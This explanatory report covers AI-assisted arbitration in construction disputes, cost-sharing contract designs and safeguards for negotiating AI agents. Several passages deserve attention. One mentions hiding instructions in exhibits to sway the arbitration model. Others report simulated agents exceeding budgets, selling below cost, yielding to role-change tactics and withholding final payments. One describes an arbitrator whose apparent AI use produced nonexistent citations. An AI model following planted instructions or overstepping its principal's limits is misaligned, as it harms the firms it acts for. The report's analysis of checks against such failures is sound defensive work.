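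From then on, the parties see nothing until the award is issued. The arbitrator edits the software's summary of the key issues, the software analyses each one, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't normally see a draft either, but they can assume the arbitrator wrote it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, the parties can agree at any time before the award to pause for up to 30 days and try to settle.

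At the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) left multi-party cases to later phases of development. The AAA has since opened the AI arbitrator to other commercial disputes, but still only for two parties and only on documents. The lighting dispute would therefore need two AI-assisted arbitrations, and the owner and the electrician would each have to consent. Using the same software might make the results more consistent, but the submissions would differ and different people might review the drafts. The three firms could reduce the risk of inconsistent results by agreeing on the same human arbitrator for both cases.

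### Projected savings and decided cases

Published figures for the tool's savings vary, and none comes with a sample of decided cases:

| Where the figure appears | Time | Cost | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law360, December 2025 | 20–25% less | about 35% less | expected savings |
| Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* | 20–25% less | at least 35% less | early testing |
| *AI Arbitrators*, a law journal article | 25–30% less | 30–50% less | prediction |
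| Bloomberg Government | 30–45 days instead of 60–75 | not given | AAA statement |
| American Arbitration Association, current page | 20–25% less | 35–45% less | "early results" |

The time figures are inconsistent. Cutting 20 to 25% from a case of 60 to 75 days leaves 45 to 60 days, but the AAA gave Bloomberg Government a figure of 30 to 45 days.

The percentages described as "early results" must have started as projections or test results rather than measurements from real cases, because nearly the same figures appeared in December 2025 and Quinn Emanuel reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026. The AAA's page does not give the number of awards issued since then, so outsiders cannot tell whether real cases have confirmed the percentages. Quinn Emanuel partly attributes the slow start to the need for both sides' consent, which is hard to get once a dispute has begun.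 A firm that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

The page also doesn't define "cost". Suppose the electrician's $15,000 is $4,000 in arbitration fees and $11,000 for lawyers and staff. Taking 35% off the total would save $5,250, but the same percentage off the fees alone would save $1,400. Only the larger saving would do much to make small claims worth bringing.

### Rehearsing the case

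In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, for launch in August. According to the AAA's *Resolution Simulator* page, one party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, checks the software's list of issues, and receives a simulated decision with reasons. No human arbitrator takes part, and the result is not binding. The need for both sides to agree has held back the AI arbitrator, but one party can use the simulator alone.

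LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) lists setting clients' expectations and refining a negotiation strategy among the simulator's uses. A general contractor could simulate the electrician's claim and its own claim against the owner before deciding whether to contest the first or pursue the second. An electrician who learns from a simulation that its best document is missing a date could look for another document before filing.

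The simulation can only be as fair as the user's account of the other side's case, and most people find it hard to argue well against themselves. If each firm presents the other's case weakly, both may come away too confident. Suppose the electrician thinks it has a 90% chance of winning the $44,000, while the general contractor puts that chance at 20%. If arbitration costs each firm $15,000, the electrician expects to end up with $24,600 and the general contractor expects to pay $23,800, so no settlement satisfies both. If both had put the chance at 60%, any payment between $11,400 and $41,400 would have seemed better to each than arbitrating. The tool would probably do more for settlement if the firms wrote the submission together.

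### Objections to AI-assisted awards

A common worry about the AI arbitrator is that the human arbitrator will simply approve its draft. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong, and warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of software. The American Arbitration Association (2025) responds that the arbitrator works on the issues and analysis before any award exists, and that arbitrators on these cases are specially trained to review AI analyses.

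Those safeguards should help, but they conflict somewhat with the promised savings, because an arbitrator who rereads every exhibit and reasons through the case from scratch saves little time. The AAA could test the reviewers by planting errors in trial drafts and publishing how many they catch. Figures on how often arbitrators change real drafts would be less informative, because a low rate could mean good drafts or careless reviews.

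Another objection concerns the training data. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained the software on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). In Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, construction lawyers ask which cases these were and who won them. If subcontractors often lost because they kept poor records, the software might learn to doubt even subcontractors with good records. Human arbitrators also pick up habits from past cases, and an experienced one may have seen far fewer than 1,500. But the parties can choose between human arbitrators with different backgrounds, whereas every user of the tool gets the same software. The AAA could check for this bias by swapping the labels "contractor" and "subcontractor" in test cases,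 where the contract terms allow it, and seeing whether the drafts change.

Parties may also write their submissions to sway the model rather than the arbitrator. A crude way to do this is to hide instructions in an exhibit, as a drafter might in a contract. A party caught doing this would damage its case, and the AAA could scan for it. It would be harder to stop a firm from running ten versions of its argument through the simulator and filing the one that wins most often. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator, so a party can practise on much the same system that will draft its award. Lawyers already rehearse with mock arbitrators, but this is expensive and the mock arbitrator doesn't go on to write the decision. The other side can rehearse too, if it can afford to, and limiting the number of simulations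 per dispute would reduce the advantage.

Gorer also fears a two-tier system in which people decide large disputes and software decides small ones. For a $44,000 claim, though, the realistic alternative to an AI-assisted award may be no decision at all. The objection is stronger when a general contractor uses its subcontract to send an electrician's $400,000 claim to the cheaper AI-assisted process.

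### The award that a Quebec court annulled

In April 2026, a Canadian court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had delegated work to AI. This was the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The dispute arose in health care, and the arbitrator had not used the American Arbitration Association's AI tool.

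Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2m from a public health body for a period when it was not paid. Its agreement allowed 90 days for written notice of a disagreement, but its association sent the notice nearly three years after the health body's refusal. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan found that none of the authorities supporting the arbitrator's legal reasoning existed. The arbitrator had cited an article, three court rulings and an arbitration award, and the reference numbers for the rulings led to unrelated cases.

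Sheehan inferred from the false citations, without expert evidence, that the arbitrator had used AI, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision and failed to check the result. The parties had chosen a particular person to decide and were entitled to that person's reasoning. Sheehan added that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong by writing out their reasons. This is also a good argument against letting software write the first draft.

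The ruling still allows arbitrators to use AI for tasks such as research and polishing text. An award with a few false references might stand if they concerned a minor point, because a court has to weigh how serious the failure was and whether it affected the result. Here the false authorities were central to the reasoning, so Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

The new arbitrator could still dismiss the claim. The Quebec Superior Court accepted that a contract can require early notice, citing a construction case in which a contractor had to notify the owner of a claim within 120 days. It also held that an arbitrator's mistake about the law is not a ground for annulling an award, after hearing that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. A general contractor with two inconsistent awards therefore cannot count on a court to correct either merely because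 it is wrong.

Courts in other countries may follow the decision. Quebec's rule allows a court to annul an award when the arbitrator departs from the agreed procedure, and Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, notes that German law has a similar provision based on the same UN model law. In the United States, the losing party in *LaPaglia v. Valve* asked a court to set aside an award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI.

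Users of the AAA's tool have agreed to an AI draft, so they would find it hard to argue that AI involvement alone broke the agreed procedure. But they have also agreed that a human arbitrator will review the draft, so an arbitrator who signed it without reading it would break that procedure. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect challenges to focus on disclosure, fair process and whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment.

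The losing party will find it difficult to prove that an arbitrator didn't exercise judgment unless there are obvious mistakes like those in Quebec. *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026) also raises this problem. The AAA could make this easier to prove by keeping each draft alongside the arbitrator's changes, but arbitrators' deliberations are normally confidential, so a court might refuse to let the losing party see those records.

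## Contract designs that reduce conflict

Even a cheap arbitration, decided on documents alone, would cost the general contractor and the electrician $15,000 each to settle a $44,000 claim. Some contracts are designed to prevent such disputes by reducing what either side can gain from them. Most of these designs are older than AI agents. The evidence on them comes from projects run by people, while the evidence on safeguards for agents comes from simulations.

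### Target-cost contracts

In a target-cost contract, the owner and the contractor agree on an expected cost, called the target. The owner pays what the work actually costs plus a fee, and the two then share any difference from the target. With T as the target, C as the actual cost and s as the contractor's share:

payment = C + fee + s × (T − C)

Suppose the whole warehouse has a $10m target cost and the two sides split any overrun or saving equally. If it costs $10.6m, each side bears $0.3m, and if it costs $9.6m, each gains $0.2m. NEC, which publishes a widely used version of this contract, calls the arrangement a pain/gain share and recommends it for larger or more complex projects.

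Sharing weakens two common reasons for disputes. Under a fixed price, a contractor that proves $100,000 of its work was extra gains $100,000. Under the 50/50 share, it gains only $50,000, because the target rises by $100,000 and the contractor gets half of the increase. Under cost-plus, a contractor that bills $100,000 of another job's labour to the warehouse gains $100,000. Under the 50/50 share, it gains only $50,000, because the false bill also reduces its share of any saving by $50,000.

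Changing the contractor's share only shifts the incentive between disputing scope and claiming false costs. At a 30% share, a dollar of disputed scope is worth 30 cents to the contractor and a dollar of false cost is worth 70 cents. The two values add up to a dollar at any share, so a contractor's agent has some reason to search both the drawings and the invoices.

The effect on the electrician depends on its own contract. If that contract has a fixed price, the electrician still gains the full $44,000 by winning its claim for the extra lights. But the general contractor has less reason to refuse the claim, because paying it would now cost the contractor at most $22,000. The owner covers the other half even if the target stays the same.

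### Inflating the target

The contractor can also make money before work starts by arguing for a higher target. Suppose it expects the warehouse to cost $10m but persuades the owner to accept a target of $10.6m. The table shows what it gains or loses, apart from its fee:

| Actual cost | Target of $10m | Target of $10.6m |
|---|---|---|
| $9.6m | +$0.2m | +$0.5m |
| $10.0m | $0 | +$0.3m |
| $10.6m | −$0.3m | $0 |

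Adding $0.6m to the target pays as much as finding $0.6m of real savings, and it is much less work. An agent could make it even easier by writing a plausible risk allowance for every item.

The owner can best respond to an inflated estimate by checking what similar buildings cost. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, warns that holding projects to their budgets encourages inflated estimates. It recommends reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on the results of comparable past projects. An owner's agent could do this quickly, but an owner that builds only one warehouse has no past projects of its own for comparison.

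Competition also limits padding, although target-cost bids are hard to compare. Suppose one bidder offers a $10.0m target and a $0.8m fee, and another offers $10.4m and $0.5m. The first bid's total is $0.1m lower. But if the work would cost either bidder $10m, the owner would pay the first $10.8m and the second $10.7m, because the owner pays only half of the extra $0.4m in the target. Perry and Barnes (2000), in *Target cost contracts*, propose ways of evaluating tenders that leave less room for manipulation. They also suggest that the owner set the fee and that the contractor's share be at least 50%. A larger share makes the final price depend less on the actual cost, which nobody knows when bids are submitted.

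In an alliance, the owner, designer and contractor share risks, make decisions unanimously and agree not to sue each other. Wood (2010), in *Comparing Cost Uplift in Infrastructure Delivery Methods*, reports that Australian governments chose their partners without price competition in 40 of 46 alliances and then negotiated the target cost. In 14 alliances that he studied closely, the cost rose by an average of 50% from the government's business case to completion, and 40 percentage points of that rise came before the parties had committed to a target cost.

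*In Pursuit of Additional Value* (Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance, 2009), a study co-led by Wood, found that actual costs in the same 14 alliances ended about 0.5% below the final targets. If contractors had padded the targets to collect a share of the savings, costs should have ended well below them. The business cases may have been too low, or the alliances may have spent whatever the target allowed. Some of the contracts paid overhead and profit as a percentage of actual cost, which would have weakened the contractors' incentive to save. In the two alliances with price competition, targets were about 5 to 10% lower than without it.

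None of the 14 had a dispute that needed settling outside the alliance. That is a benefit, though some of these governments may have paid for it in advance by agreeing to a generous target.

### Open books

The sharing formula works only if the owner can check the actual cost. Target-cost contracts therefore usually require open-book accounts, which let the owner inspect the contractor's invoices, payroll and other cost records.

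Cost checks fell behind on Britain's High Speed Two railway. Its main civil engineering contracts follow NEC's target-cost model, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *High Speed 2 Line* page. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) found that the incentives to control costs "had not worked as intended". By March 2025, checks on these and the station contracts were an average of 21 months behind, with nearly £5bn of costs still to be checked. By May 2026, the railway company and its contractors had identified about £500m of costs that fell outside the contracts or lacked records.

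Poor checking was only part of the problem. Rail Engineer's *Resetting HS2* reports that the company's chief executive told MPs that contractors could not price the risks at the start, so they excluded many of them, and that they had no incentive to maximise productivity. Exclusions bring back the disputes of a fixed-price contract, because the contractor gains by showing that an overrun came from an excluded risk. Stewart (2025), in *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, called these contracts "a collective failure" of the company, its suppliers and the bodies that approved them.

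An agent that matches each invoice to a timesheet and a delivery record could prevent such a backlog. It would help most if the owner acted on the results every month. Under NEC's contract, the contractor's share is calculated at the end of the project, whereas a newer British form from the Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT) allows it to be calculated at interim stages, according to the RICS Construction Journal. Clifford Chance's *Much to Gain from the Pain?* (2025) points out that monthly sharing avoids having to recover money from the contractor at completion. This matters with agents because some in ContractSim withheld the final payment once they had everything they wanted.

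### Project bank accounts

A project bank account addresses a different source of conflict, the general contractor's control over the electrician's money. In *Project bank accounts for subcontractors (PBAs)*, Western Australia's Department of Finance describes a trust account that pays the general contractor and its subcontractors at the same time. The department uses one on most of its building contracts above A$1.5m. With such an account, a general contractor's agent can't delay an approved payment to improve its principal's cash flow.

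The account doesn't help with payments that the general contractor hasn't approved, so the $44,000 for the lights would stay in dispute. The department's *Project bank accounts for contractors* states that a general contractor can still withhold money from a subcontractor that fails to meet its obligations, and that either firm can run into financial difficulty.

*Fair Payment and Project Bank Accounts*, by Crossrail, the company that built a railway under London, recommends these accounts for major projects. Crossrail expects subcontractors to add less to their tenders for the risk of late payment, though it does not present this as a measured result. If the electrician normally adds 2%, the saving on the electrical package would be about $18,000. In 2023 the British government declined to make the accounts compulsory, partly because they do not always suit short supply chains or very small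 subcontractors, according to Designing Buildings' *Project bank account*.

### Early warnings

NEC contracts require each side to warn the other as soon as it notices something that could raise the cost or delay the work. If a contractor should have given a warning and didn't, the owner can price the resulting change as though the contractor had given it.

Suppose the electrician notices that a planned air duct will block its cable tray. Moving the tray costs $3,000 before the duct goes up and $15,000 afterwards. If the electrician is paid its costs plus 10% for changes, waiting raises its profit from $300 to $1,500. Under the early-warning rule, it would receive $3,300 either way, so waiting would turn the $300 profit into an $11,700 loss.

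An agent that compares new drawings every day could find many of these clashes in time. As with claim notices, it could also flood the other firm with precautionary warnings. The contract would discourage this if it required each warning to include an estimated cost and a deadline for the decision.

Evidence from Hong Kong favours NEC contracts overall but doesn't isolate the effect of their early warnings. NEC reports that the government compared 37 NEC projects with 280 similar projects under its traditional contracts, and that the NEC projects finished significantly earlier on average, especially those with target costs. Singapore's Building and Construction Authority puts the savings at 10% in time and 2% in cost.

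### One contract for the whole team

In integrated project delivery, the owner, designer and general contractor sign a single contract, and major subcontractors can join. The firms typically put their profit into a shared pool that shrinks if the project overruns, and they give up most claims against each other. Ashcraft (2024), a lawyer who has structured more than 150 such projects, argues in *Transforming project delivery* that this removes causes of poor performance built into ordinary contracts.

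The pool gives firms a reason to help each other. Suppose the electrician could do $5,000 of extra work that saves the roofer $20,000. Under separate fixed prices, the electrician has no reason to offer. If the project covers the electrician's costs and the electrician holds 10% of the pool, the $15,000 net saving earns it $1,500. But it would also keep 90 cents of every dollar it overbilled, since its share of the pool would shrink by only 10 cents, so the arrangement depends heavily on open-book accounting.

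Sharing also protects firms from paying for mistakes they didn't make. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models how profits change when each firm pays for the overruns it incurs instead of those it caused. Construction subcontractors earn $61m less under fixed prices and $11m less under performance-based contracts, in 1987 dollars.

Integrated project delivery has shown good results on real projects. *Quantifying Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery System* (Asmar et al., 2013) covers 35 projects and reports that integrated ones did better on 14 measures, with no significant cost premium. *Benchmark Performance Metrics for Integrated Project Delivery* (Hanna, 2016) reports that change orders took an average of 1.9 weeks to process on integrated projects and 4.8 weeks on typical ones. *Comparative Analysis of Project Performance Between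 Different Project Delivery Systems* (Ibrahim and Hanna, 2019) compares 109 projects under four systems and reports significant differences in cost, schedule, quality, communication and the handling of changes.

These comparisons have a selection problem, because cooperative owners choose cooperative contracts. If patient owners with good designs average 5% overruns under any contract, difficult owners average 15%, and only the patient owners choose integrated delivery, then integrated delivery will look ten points better even if it has no effect. The advantage shrinks in analyses that control for some differences between projects, and sometimes it is no longer statistically significant.

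Participants' own opinions are even less reliable. ENR's *Most Integrated Project Delivery Veterans Laud the Multi-Party Contract Model, Say Researchers* reports that more than 80% of respondents to a survey said integrated delivery performed better than other methods, but the survey was sponsored by a group that promotes integrated delivery. Participants in the Australian study also believed their alliances had achieved outstanding results, but the Department of Treasury and Finance, Victoria, reports that the researchers found little sign of this.

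### Limits and checks for agents

A cooperative contract doesn't stop an agent from making a bad deal. The simplest safeguard is a spending or price limit, but a limit in the agent's instructions isn't enough. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer sales and found that two weak models exceeded their budgets in over 10% of cases. A stronger model, o4-mini, sometimes sold below cost when the buyer had very little money.

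A separate program can enforce an agent's limits by checking its actions before they take effect. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program with fifty simulated buyers, who used tactics such as extremely low offers and attempts to change the seller's role. Without the program, a seller built on GPT-5.4-mini reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, but only 12% of negotiations ended in a deal with no violation. With the program, 96% ended in a deal with no violation.

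Much of that improvement came from correcting bad offers rather than only blocking them. In tests with another model, the share of negotiations that ended in valid deals rose from 60% with blocking alone to 94% when the program also corrected offers. But when a price is below the seller's minimum, the program raises it only to that minimum. If the electrician entered its $860,000 cost as the minimum, a correction could lead it to sign for no profit. It should enter a higher figure and have a person approve any lower price.

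Checks on words work less well than checks on numbers. Shi and colleagues still recorded violations in 57% of one model's negotiations with hostile buyers when fixed limits were the only safeguard. Three extra privacy rules reduced the rate to 31%.

A price limit can be extended to a profit check. Liang and Xu recommend one for small models, which accepted many loss-making deals in their simulation, but they didn't test it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) instructs agents to calculate the payoff before every offer, but this still relies on the model to follow the instruction.

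Structured offers limit what an agent can reveal and how it can be tricked. When Liang and Xu allowed agents to send only numbers and a yes or no, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. On the $60,000 surplus between the general contractor and the electrician, the second drop is a loss of about $1,600, which is modest in exchange for removing lies and planted instructions. The loss would probably be larger for a subcontract with dozens of terms to explain. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compromises by having code choose its simulated negotiators' prices and a language model write only the accompanying messages.

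Logs that both sides can inspect would help settle arguments about who approved what, but nobody seems to have tested them in negotiations. Shi and colleagues' program keeps an audit record for the firm that runs it. Sharing that whole record would expose the firm's limits, so the firms should share only messages, times and approvals. Each could also give the other a digital fingerprint of its private log, which would reveal later tampering without revealing the contents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a checking layer between the agents, which would be a natural place to keep the shared record.

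No study has directly tested human approval of risky clauses either. Shi and colleagues included a step for referring hard cases to a person, but in their experiments a program handled those cases. A firm should probably require approval for only a few terms, such as indemnity, payment conditions and delay damages, so that its reviewers have time to check each one.

### A neutral intermediary

A language model can also work for both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested one with people who had just made a deal. The idea comes from Howard Raiffa's 1985 proposal that a neutral person look for improvements after the parties sign, with the original deal as the fallback.

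Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain from a teacher to a small business owner. In the control group, any deal was final. In the other group, after the buyer and seller agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed them separately for three minutes. A second agent then used the interviews and the original deal to write a new deal, which took effect only if both the buyer and seller accepted it.

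Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Average satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and people rated their deals as fairer. The model changed the price in only two pairs. It mostly added terms, such as payment timing and who would handle the transfer, that people had seldom written down themselves.

The experiment doesn't show how much these terms were worth. Yang and Nyarko measured opinions rather than financial results, and the control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most $3, and participants were told that partners were not competing for it. Older software did much worse at the same task, and in one earlier study only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved their deal.

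### Lies and longer chains

Settling the price first gives people less reason to lie. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is being negotiated, but can safely mention it afterwards. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

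Lying can still be profitable, because any improvement creates a new surplus to divide. Suppose the general contractor would save $20,000 if the electrician started two weeks early, which would cost the electrician $4,000. If both are honest, the model might propose a $12,000 payment, leaving each $8,000 better off. If the electrician claims that starting early costs $16,000, the model proposes $18,000, and the electrician gains $14,000. If the general contractor also lies and claims to save only $10,000, the claimed cost exceeds the claimed saving, so the model proposes no deal and neither side gains.

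The right to refuse protects a firm only if it can judge the offer. A general contractor that pays for an early start because the electrician falsely said it had the switchgear in stock will be worse off than under the original deal. The model should therefore request evidence of important facts, or make payment depend on those facts being true.

Construction firms also have more reason to keep secrets than strangers negotiating the sale of a web domain, because they will bargain again over changes to the work. If the electrician tells the model about a cash shortage, the model might propose faster payment, and the general contractor would infer the reason from the proposal. The electrician could then get a worse price on the next change.

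In a contract chain, two firms might also agree to a change that benefits them at a third's expense. The general contractor and the electrician would both gain from cheaper light fittings if the owner didn't notice, so the owner needs a veto over anything that affects the building. An early start might require changes to both the prime contract and the subcontract. Those changes should take effect together or not at all.

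Each additional firm that can veto a deal makes agreement less likely. In the experiment, about 93% of individuals accepted the new deal. If three firms each accepted at that rate and decided independently, all three would agree about 80% of the time. Thirty firms would all agree only about 10% of the time, so an intermediary on a building project should look for small improvements that involve only a few firms.
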